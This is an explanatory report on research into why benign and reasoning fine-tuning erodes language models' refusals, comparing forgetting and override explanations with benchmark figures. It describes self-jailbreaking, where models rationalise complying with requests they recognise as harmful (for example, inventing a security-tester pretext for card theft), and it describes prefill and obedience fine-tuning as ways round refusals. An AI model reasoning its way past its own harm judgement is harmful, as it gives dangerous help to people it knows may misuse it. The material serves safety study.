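# Catastrophic Forgetting or Behavioral Override: Why Benign Fine-Tuning Makes Language Models Stop Refusing

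## Refusal loss after benign fine-tuning, and two explanations of it

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons, harassment and similar harms. But when someone trains a finished model further on harmless material, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions, the new version frequently answers harmful requests that the old one refused. One such model is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained further on about 47,000 mathematics problems. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to this model and eight other reasoning models. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions gave them to between 60 and 95%.

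Mathematics problems contain no harmful answers for a model to imitate, so when training on them makes a model stop refusing, the cause must be the training's effect on what the model learned earlier. One explanation is that the new training erases the earlier learning, and the other is that the earlier learning remains in the model but a stronger habit of answering overrides it.

### How developers train refusal in

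Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has not been trained to decline requests. Developers then add refusals, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals of harmful requests, so that those responses become more probable. In preference training, they use comparisons between two responses to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a scoring model to people's comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists RLHF and DPO as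 the typical safety steps before release.

The developers of OLMo 3, an open model family, published checkpoints from each training stage, so we can see when refusal appears. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After SFT, the rate was 3.0% in the branch for ordinary chat and 8.9% in the branch for step-by-step reasoning. DPO then raised the rate in both branches. The final models' rates were 3.9% for chat and 7.6% for reasoning. In this family, at least, most of the refusal came from imitating examples during SFT.

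The OLMo developers also trained the base model directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no refusal training beforehand. That version scored 35.1% on the same test, slightly below the base model, and scored slightly above it on a second benchmark. The large rises occur in models that had already learned to refuse.

### Benign fine-tuning and reasoning training

Benign fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on data with no harmful content and no refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write the quantity that such training minimizes as

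$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, D is the new dataset, x is a prompt in D, y is its response, and π is the probability the model assigns to that response. Minimizing L makes the responses in D more probable. The formula does not account for anything outside D, so any change in how the model handles harmful requests is a side effect. Screening the data does not help much either, because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out, the toxicity filters that catch openly harmful examples let benign ones through.

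Reasoning training, which produces models like UniReason, teaches a model to write a chain of thought before its final answer. The training problems are usually in mathematics, science or code. Trainers can use SFT on step-by-step solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct results. The amount of data varies enormously. Training s1.1, a model series that several of the studies below use, took only 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles.

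*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process for producing a reasoning model, with reasoning training first and safety training second. This order comes from DeepSeek's account of how it built its R1 model. Many openly available reasoning models have been through only the first stage.

### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. For a set H of such requests, Guo and colleagues define it as

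$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\,[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the judge marks the response unsafe and 0 otherwise. The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, where a tester disguises a request so that the model won't refuse it. The requests here are not disguised, so there is no attack in that sense. "Harmful score", "harmfulness rate" and "unsafe rate" are other names for the same kind of ratio.

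The judge is nearly always another language model, and the results depend heavily on which scores the researchers count. Yong and Bach had GPT-5 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted everything above 1. Under their rubric, an answer that is mostly unhelpful but contains one real detail can get a 2. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used GPT-4 and a different five-point scale, and their harmfulness rate counts only the 5s. A half-useful answer therefore counts toward Yong and Bach's figure but not toward Qi and colleagues'.

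A reasoning model can write out harmful instructions in its chain of thought and then refuse in its final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore use two scores, one for violations in the final answer and one for violations in either the answer or the reasoning. Yong and Bach scored only the answer. Latif and colleagues also warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable, so the useful comparison in what follows is between the same model before and after fine-tuning, on one test with one judge.

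### How large the effect is

Three of the reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested were fine-tuned from the same model, Qwen-32B-Instruct. On 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails dataset, judged by that project's own classifier, the starting model had a harmful score of 16.70. The fine-tuned models scored 29.50 (LIMO-32B), 50.70 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) and 60.40 (s1.1-32B), so the rise ranged from about 13 to about 44 points depending on the training recipe. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 40.76% for the starting model to 63.40% for s1.1-32B. The harmful score rose more in models that gained more on a graduate-level science test, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The harmful score also covers more than dangerous help, since one harmful question that Huang and colleagues print as an example asks for the Spanish version of an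 English swear word.

Other reasoning models show the same loss of refusals at intermediate sizes. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that OT-7B, which descends from the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave harmful responses to over 40% of the requests in one benchmark and nearly 30% in another.

The problem predates reasoning models. Qi and colleagues first reported it for ordinary instruction data in 2023, when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday requests with helpful responses. One pass through the data raised the harmfulness rate in every case they tested. Guo and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised models' attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

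Benign fine-tuning does not always reduce refusals, and the reduction is not always large. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned several models on 10,000 reasoning examples and looked for cases where safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. This happened in the 3-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, where the harmfulness rate roughly doubled. They did not find the pattern in two runs at 14 billion parameters, or in comparable models from Google and Mistral. In the Mistral model, reasoning got worse and harmful answers did not increase.

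| Study | Model and new training data | Requests | Judge, and what counts as harmful | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 330 | GPT-4, top score only | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 330 | GPT-4, top score only | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen-32B-Instruct, s1.1 reasoning data | 1,000 | BeaverTails classifier, harmful or not | 16.7% | 60.4% |
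| Yong and Bach | Nine reasoning models, various data | 313 | GPT-5, 2 or more out of 5 | under 5% | 60–95% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mixed reasoning data | 300 | GPT-4o-mini, request fulfilled | 13.3% | 25.3% |

Writing a chain of thought could account for part of the gap between a chat model and its reasoning version, even without the change in weights. Latif and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models, which let users turn the chain of thought on or off. With identical weights, turning it on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. This effect is real, but it probably doesn't fully explain a rise of 44 points.

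### Layers, activations and weights

Much of the evidence on the two explanations comes from inside the models, so some anatomy is necessary. All of them are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result:

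$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(what layer } \ell \text{ computes)}$$

The running total h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token according to those scores. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token; the 7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

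A model's weights are the stored numbers that training changes, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are computed afresh for each prompt. Each activation is a vector, so it marks a point in a space of 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions. If the activations for prompts the model refuses lie in a different region from those for prompts it answers, the line from the average of one group to the average of the other gives a direction. A researcher can measure a new prompt's position along that direction and repeat the measurement after fine-tuning.

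Fine-tuning itself comes in two main forms. Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, give the standard formula for a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

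B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, so there are far fewer numbers to train than in the full matrix. A square matrix with 3,584 rows holds about 12.8 million weights, whereas a rank-1 addition to it has 7,168 numbers to train. The trainer also chooses whether to apply these additions to the attention modules, the MLP modules or both.

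LoRA can cause forgetting even though it leaves the original weights W unchanged, because the model computes with the sum of W and an added term, and that term can cancel part of what W does. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals on small datasets but gave less protection on larger ones. Deleting the added term always restores the original model exactly.

### The two explanations

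Catastrophic forgetting is an old idea in neural network research. A network stores many abilities in the same weights, and training on a new task adjusts those weights for that task alone, so earlier abilities that depended on the old values degrade. On this account, reasoning training erases what the model had learned by overwriting the weights it used to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or the weights that linked harmful requests to refusals.

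The behavioral override explanation is that the earlier learning remains in the model, but a stronger tendency to answer determines the output. Guo and colleagues describe refusal as a matter of routing. In their account, safety training connects internal states that mark a request as harmful to a refusal at the output, and benign fine-tuning disrupts that connection while the states persist. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of the argument in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They split performance on a task into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge, and call forgetting spurious when only task alignment has declined. They find it implausible that ten new examples could wipe out safety training on more than 100,000. This is reasonable but not proof, since a small change in the right place can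 do a lot of damage. Qi and colleagues had also designed those ten examples to make a model obedient, which is a harsher treatment than fine-tuning on mathematics.

Qi and colleagues had already raised both possibilities in 2023, as catastrophic forgetting and as a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. The two explanations are compatible. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps before decaying too. Refusal is very different from an artificial grammar, but if the pattern carries over, short and very long fine-tuning runs could call for different explanations.

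How much work it takes to repair such a model depends on which explanation is right. If fine-tuning has overridden the refusal behavior, a few refusal examples should be enough to restore it. If the model has lost what it learned, the developer has to teach it again, and safety training lowered reasoning accuracy in tests by Huang and colleagues. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that using LoRA for safety training avoids most of that loss.

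Which explanation is right also affects how far to trust the repaired model. If fine-tuning overrides the original safety training, a repair should bring all of it back, including refusals for kinds of harm that the repair examples didn't cover. If fine-tuning makes the model forget that training, the repaired model may refuse only requests that resemble the examples, and a test that uses similar requests would not expose the gap. An early result from Qi and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its harmfulness rate still ended up between 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 5.5% for the original model. This did not surprise them, because the original model had gone through RLHF, while their mixture contained only supervised examples.

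## What each explanation predicts

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm, decide to refuse because of it, and write the refusal. Catastrophic forgetting can damage any of these steps. Under behavioral override, the model still recognizes the harm, and this still pushes it toward refusing, but a stronger tendency to answer outweighs that push.

A small formula makes the difference clearer. Let s(x) stand for how strongly the request x registers as harmful, w for how strongly that signal pushes the model toward refusing, and b for the model's general tendency to answer. The model refuses when

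$$w \cdot s(x) > b$$

The formula is simpler than any real model, but it shows how the claims differ. If fine-tuning makes the model forget how to recognize harm, s(x) becomes about the same for a bomb recipe as for a bread recipe. If the model forgets the link between recognition and refusal, w drops toward zero. If fine-tuning overrides refusal instead, s and w stay the same and b rises.

Dividing both sides by w shows that the model refuses when s(x) is greater than b/w, so halving w has the same effect on refusals as doubling b. Counting harmful answers therefore can't distinguish a weakened link from an override, no matter how many requests the test contains. Researchers have to look inside the model or intervene on it. For example, they can artificially strengthen the harm signal and measure how much the tendency to refuse rises. This rise should match the original model's if the link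 is intact and be smaller if the link is weaker.

### The predictions side by side

| Test | Forgetting of harm recognition | Forgetting of the link | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether a request is harmful | More mistakes than before fine-tuning | As accurate as before | As accurate as before |
| Remind the model in the prompt to refuse harmful requests | Little effect, or refusals of harmless requests too | Some refusals return | Refusals return |
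| Read the internal signals | Harmful and harmless requests look alike | Harm signal present, refusal signal weak | Both signals present, but a stronger signal for answering |
| Remove the new skill | Refusals stay lost | Refusals stay lost | Refusals return |
| Retrain on a few refusals | Slow, and limited to the kinds of harm in the examples | Fast | Fast, and covers other kinds of harm |

If a reminder in the prompt restores refusals, the model can still recognize harm, but it may have lost the link between recognizing harm and refusing. The reminder could work without that link, because the model can follow a written instruction to refuse whatever it recognizes as harmful. Removing the new skill is informative only if it removes the tendency to answer and leaves the other effects of fine-tuning alone. Deleting the whole LoRA addition doesn't meet this condition, since it restores the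 original model whichever explanation is right.

### Fine-tuning and the inferred task

The idea of override predates the reasoning models that researchers now apply it to. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning changes which task it infers. The model can then keep the ability to do the old task without using it. If this applies to refusal, a model fine-tuned on thousands of mathematics problems would treat a question about credit card fraud as another problem to solve.

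The prompting test in the table follows from this idea. If the model has only misidentified the task, a prompt that makes the task clear should restore the old behavior without retraining.

### Shallow safety alignment

A second line of work examined how much safety training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, which they called shallow safety alignment. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

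They then started each base model's response with a refusal phrase. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma-7B. Base models learn from their training text how refusals continue, so safety training can get most of its effect by supplying the opening. Mathematics training is also unlikely to destroy the ability to write refusals, since models have it before safety training.

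To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions token by token on harmful answers. At position k of an answer y to a request x, they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. It was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

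There is a simple reason why training can stop there. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_{>1} \mid x, y_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the harmful answer becomes very improbable even if the second factor never changes. This protection weakens when someone else supplies the opening. After Qi and colleagues inserted the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Inserting forty tokens raised this only to 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the lost protection.

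Fine-tuning damages the same place. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions changed most at the start of the response. That was harmful data, but they also tested whether protecting the opening tokens would preserve refusals during benign fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the training signal at each token position t by

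$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

Here σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model assigns a token a higher probability than the original did, which slows further change. A larger β makes the weight shrink sooner. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

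On a summarization dataset, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 3.2%. The constrained model's summaries were almost as good, scoring 50.1 compared with 51.7. On a dataset of database queries, the rates were 15.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it. This is fairly strong evidence that, in these cases, fine-tuning reduced refusals by changing the model's opening tokens. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, because fine-tuning the same model on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the rate only to 3.3%, which left little damage to prevent. The Gemma model lost almost no refusals on any of the three datasets.

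Shallow alignment explains why refusals disappear so easily, but it fits both explanations, because a behavior that depends on a few opening tokens is easy to overwrite and easy to outweigh. In reasoning models, the first tokens start a chain of thought instead of an answer. Reasoning training therefore gives the model a new way to begin every response, at the point where the older models began their refusals. That may be part of why reasoning training is so damaging, but these experiments used models without a chain of thought and can't confirm it.

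Later work tried to make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of responses that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. With five harmful tokens inserted, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the model also lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training and measures how strongly it suppresses unsafe text at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

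*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through a response, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as the response went on, while activations at ordinary response tokens gave a much weaker signal. Because a model's activations can still indicate harm when it is well into a harmful answer, a failure to refuse is poor evidence that the model no longer recognizes harm.

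### Spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues supplied the most direct demonstration that performance can collapse while knowledge survives. They write their split between task alignment and knowledge as a sum:

$$\text{task performance} = \text{task alignment} + \text{underlying knowledge}$$

The plus sign is loose, since in their main experiment performance nearly vanished with the knowledge intact. A product would describe that better.

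For that experiment they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about people it had read about. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

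To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves covered different facts, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. Accuracy on the unseen half was nearly 100% for a model from the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% for one from the end. Before the retraining, then, the model still had nearly all of the facts but could not retrieve them to answer the old questions.

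Their formal definition follows the same logic. Let M_A be the model after it learns task A, M_B the same model after further training on task B, and M_A′ the model after a final round of training on data that shares no knowledge with A or B. If L_A is the average error on task A, forgetting is spurious when

$$L_A(M_B) \gg L_A(M_A) \quad\text{and}\quad L_A(M_{A'}) = L_A(M_A)$$

The effect also appears on real tasks, without any deliberate repair. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. Its score on classifying statements about monetary policy was 71% after it learned that task, 0% after it learned to answer science questions, and 62% after it learned a set of arithmetic problems. The arithmetic problems can't have taught it monetary policy. Random guessing should score above zero on a classification task, so at 0% the model had probably stopped giving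 answers of the right kind.

The safety test is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ten obedience examples from the 2023 study, and the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0% to 99.80%. They then trained it on ten refusals, which the original model had written in response to other harmful requests, and the share fell to 0.77%. Each round of training took ten steps.

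This matches what override predicts about relearning, but the biography experiment is so persuasive because its retraining data could not contain the tested facts. This test lacks that safeguard, since the ten repair examples demonstrate the behavior it measures. A model might learn from them simply to refuse, and one of the ten is a refusal to explain how to evict a tenant legally. The score can't be used to detect this problem because it covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

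Spurious forgetting may not be the same as override, either. Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier training on the old questions, and concluded that those steps mainly undid the alignment with the old task. In the formula at the start of this section, that looks more like a fall in w than a rise in b. They traced much of the effect to the bottom layers. In the safety test, freezing the bottom six layers during the obedience training held the failure rate to 1.15%.

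In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) combined this work with shallow alignment and argued that forgetting is spurious and reversible when only the first few output tokens have lost their alignment. Wang measured depth on text classification rather than refusal, and found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's alignment score fell from 0.85 at the first token to 0.42 at the tenth. Wang also attributes the disruption mainly to the output layer, which is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' emphasis on the bottom layers.

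### What researchers mean by forgetting

Part of the disagreement in this field comes from the definition of "forgetting". In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure forgetting as the change in a model's misalignment rate, the share of its responses to harmful requests that GPT-4.1 scores at 3 or more out of 5. This measure counts any rise in harmful answers as forgetting, even one caused entirely by override.

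Their theory is hard to place for the same reason. They want to move beyond catastrophic forgetting as the explanation for how fine-tuning disturbs safety, and they propose that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. But the classic account of catastrophic forgetting is that new learning disrupts old learning in shared parts of a network. Later in the paper, they describe the effect as an instance of catastrophic forgetting.

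Yan and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with reasoning, and also on the same problems with answers that only required copying earlier text. The misalignment rate rose by 5.27 percentage points with reasoning and fell by 0.05 points with copying. This suggests that learning to reason, rather than exposure to text that looks like mathematics, increases misalignment. However, copying is an easy task, so training on it may simply have changed the weights less.

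Yong and Bach use "forgetting" differently again. They describe earlier studies of catastrophic forgetting, including the one by Kotha and colleagues, as cases in which refusal is "simply suppressed and forgotten". In this report, suppression and forgetting are opposites, because a model can't suppress a behavior it no longer has. Kotha and colleagues themselves propose that the model infers a different task, which is closer to override. Yong and Bach distinguish their own finding from forgetting because, they say, reasoning models often recognize that they should refuse but then reason their way into complying. Wang defines true forgetting as a shift in a model's internal representations of the old task that exceeds a set threshold, regardless of the model's behavior.

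Some of these disputes are therefore only about words. No experiment can settle whether a rise in harmful answers should be called "forgetting", or whether the loss of the link is real or spurious forgetting. Other disputes concern facts that researchers can check and agree on even if they define "forgetting" differently. They can test whether the fine-tuned model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether a stronger harm signal still makes it refuse, and whether a repair restores refusals for kinds of harm that the repair examples left out.

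### A new decision, or a damaged link

Yong and Bach describe a third possibility, which they call self-jailbreaking. A model can recognize harm and lean toward refusing when it reads a request, then reason its way to complying in its chain of thought. In one of their examples, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, and the model assumes, with no evidence in the request, that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defenses.

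In terms of the formula, the harm signal itself is strong at the end of the prompt and weakens as the model writes, before the final answer begins. None of the columns in the table predicts that pattern. This account also predicts that a model will refuse more often if it has to answer without a chain of thought, and Yong and Bach cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues that found this. But an override that came only from the habit of writing a chain of thought would predict the same thing, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Both can also occur together. Yong and Bach suggest that reasoning training first makes the model more inclined to comply, and that the model then plays down the harm so that it can comply.

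In the mixed case, the model still recognizes harmful requests, but the link between recognition and refusal is damaged. The routing account of Guo and colleagues fits better here than under strict override, because it says that fine-tuning disrupts this link. Yan and colleagues report some evidence for the mixed case from Qwen3-4B. They computed one direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and another that separates requests the model refused from requests it fulfilled. With the chain of thought turned off, the model's activations separated both pairs. After fine-tuning on a reasoning task, the separation between refused and fulfilled requests deteriorated. A damaged link would produce this result, but so might a strong tendency to answer that overwhelms the refusal signal.

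Retraining alone may not distinguish these possibilities, because a model with a damaged link should also recover quickly. It can already detect harmful requests and only has to learn to refuse them. A base model that can detect harmful requests might learn this just as fast. Quick recovery is evidence of surviving refusal training only if the fine-tuned model needs fewer examples than a comparable model that never had such training, a difference known as relearning savings.

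## Tests of whether the model still recognizes harm

The simplest test of harm recognition is to show the model a request and ask whether it is safe. Researchers can also add text to the prompt, or write the first words of the answer, and see whether refusals return. These tests don't change the weights, so any refusal that returns must come from something already in the model or from the text the researchers supplied. The main difficulty is telling those two sources apart.

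### Asking the model to label requests

Yong and Bach ran the labeling test on the same nine reasoning models that had stopped refusing. They reused the 313 requests in the StrongReject benchmark and asked after each one whether it was safe or unsafe, defining "unsafe" as violating ethical guidelines or potentially causing harm. Each model labeled 95 to 99% of the requests unsafe.

The models have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and are based on Qwen, Llama and Phi models. The three s1.1 models learned to reason through SFT, UniReason through reinforcement learning, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning through both, so the result doesn't depend on one training recipe.

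These models also gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95% of the same requests, so the two groups of requests must overlap. Even for a model at the bottom of both ranges, the share of requests that it labeled unsafe in one run and answered harmfully in another is at least

$$0.60 + 0.95 - 1 = 0.55$$

So more than half of the time, such a model gave a harmful answer to a request it could correctly label. This is hard to explain if the model had lost its ability to recognize harm, at least in requests as plain as these.

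However, every request in StrongReject is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would also score 100%. To rule that out, researchers would need to include harmless requests, preferably some that sound alarming. Yong and Bach had such questions, such as "How to kill a Python process?" (a Python process is a running computer program), but they used them for a different analysis. It seems unlikely that nine models with such different training would all develop the same fault, but results on harmless requests would show whether they had.

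The question also prompts the model to check for harm. A model could start complying with a fraud request without assessing harm at all, and still label the request correctly when asked.

### Harm in the chain of thought

The chain of thought gives some evidence of whether the model recognizes harm without being asked. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach found, the model correctly reasoned that the request was harmful and illegal. Sometimes this recognition also appears in the final answer. When they asked s1.1-7B how to create a website promoting white supremacy, it first called such a site illegal and unethical, then gave a step-by-step guide to building a mock one "for educational purposes or satire".

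The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yong and Bach's definition of self-jailbreaking includes recognizing harm. They used GPT-5 to find the relevant sentences, and instructed it that self-jailbreaking happens when the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and rationalizes complying anyway. They therefore counted signs of recognition in cases that GPT-5 had selected partly for showing recognition.

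Self-jailbreaking also accounts for only 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may have recognized the harm without writing it down, or it may never have considered whether the request was harmful. The labeling test is better evidence for those answers because it covers every request.

### Recognition without safety training

Even a perfect score on the labeling test would not show that any safety training survived, because a model could learn which requests are harmful before any developer trains it to refuse them. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of crimes, weapons and abuse, along with people's opinions of them.

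In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the activations at intermediate layers. They report that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and can distinguish malicious from normal inputs in the early layers. On their account, safety training connects those early concepts to what they call "emotion guesses" in the middle layers, and then to the tokens that begin a refusal.

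In the formula from the previous section, this means s(x), the harm signal, comes from pretraining, while w, the link from that signal to refusal, comes from safety training. A model could lose everything safety training gave it and keep s(x). It would then label every request correctly but refuse none. Guo and colleagues also attribute representations of harmful content to pretraining. High labeling accuracy fits their view that fine-tuning disrupts the link, but it fits equally well with fine-tuning having erased it.

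There is also evidence that labeling and answering depend on different weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) located weights that contributed heavily to harmful answers but little to ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These were about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, but could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. Although this intervention made models safer, whereas benign fine-tuning makes them less safe, it shows that a model's responses to harmful requests can change drastically while its ability to recognize them remains intact.

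The labeling test therefore counts against only one possibility, that the model has forgotten how to recognize harm. To test the link between recognizing harm and refusing, researchers have to see whether they can get the model to refuse.

### Reminders and demonstrations in the prompt

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* describes an attempt to do this with prompts alone. The researchers used two models from DeepSeek's R1-distilled series, one based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tried three existing methods for making models refuse:

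- In-context defense (ICD) puts worked examples of refusing before the user's request. As *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) explains, each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the refusals can come from asking a safety-trained model.
- Prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) adds a piece of text that an optimization procedure has found to increase refusals, here one meant to carry over between models.
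- Self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly.

The researchers measured harmful answers to two sets of requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, using a version of Llama trained to judge safety. They also measured math accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Added prompt | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | None | 29% | 33% | 88% |
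| | ICD | 1% | 17% | 77% |
| | PAT | 21% | 19% | 81% |
| | Self-reminder | 13% | 27% | 75% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | None | 29% | 45% | 92% |
| | ICD | 1% | 23% | 81% |
| | PAT | 11% | 29% | 87% |
| | Self-reminder | 17% | 34% | 83% |

Every prompt reduced harmful answers on both benchmarks. The researchers concluded that reasoning training had not removed the models' safety mechanisms and that prompts could partly reactivate them.

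ICD only partly restored refusal. It nearly eliminated harmful answers on AdvBench but only about halved them on JailbreakBench, whereas a prompt that fully restored the earlier refusal behavior should have worked on both. One possible reason for the difference is that the demonstrations resembled the AdvBench requests more closely, since the method allows examples from any collection of harmful prompts. If so, the models were learning from the examples in the prompt, and the result is weaker evidence of what they remembered.

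The fall in mathematics accuracy also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers saw a trade-off between safety and reasoning. They took it as a clue that active reasoning suppresses refusal, and tested this by removing reasoning-related neurons. But in the table, larger safety gains don't consistently come with larger losses of accuracy. In the Llama-based model, the self-reminder lowered accuracy the most (13 points) and reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench the least (6 points). In the Qwen-based model, PAT reduced harmful answers more than the self-reminder did on both benchmarks and lowered accuracy less. Extra text in the prompt may distract a model from a mathematics problem, or it may make the model refuse some problems. GSM8K accuracy can't distinguish between these effects, because refusals and wrong answers both count as errors.

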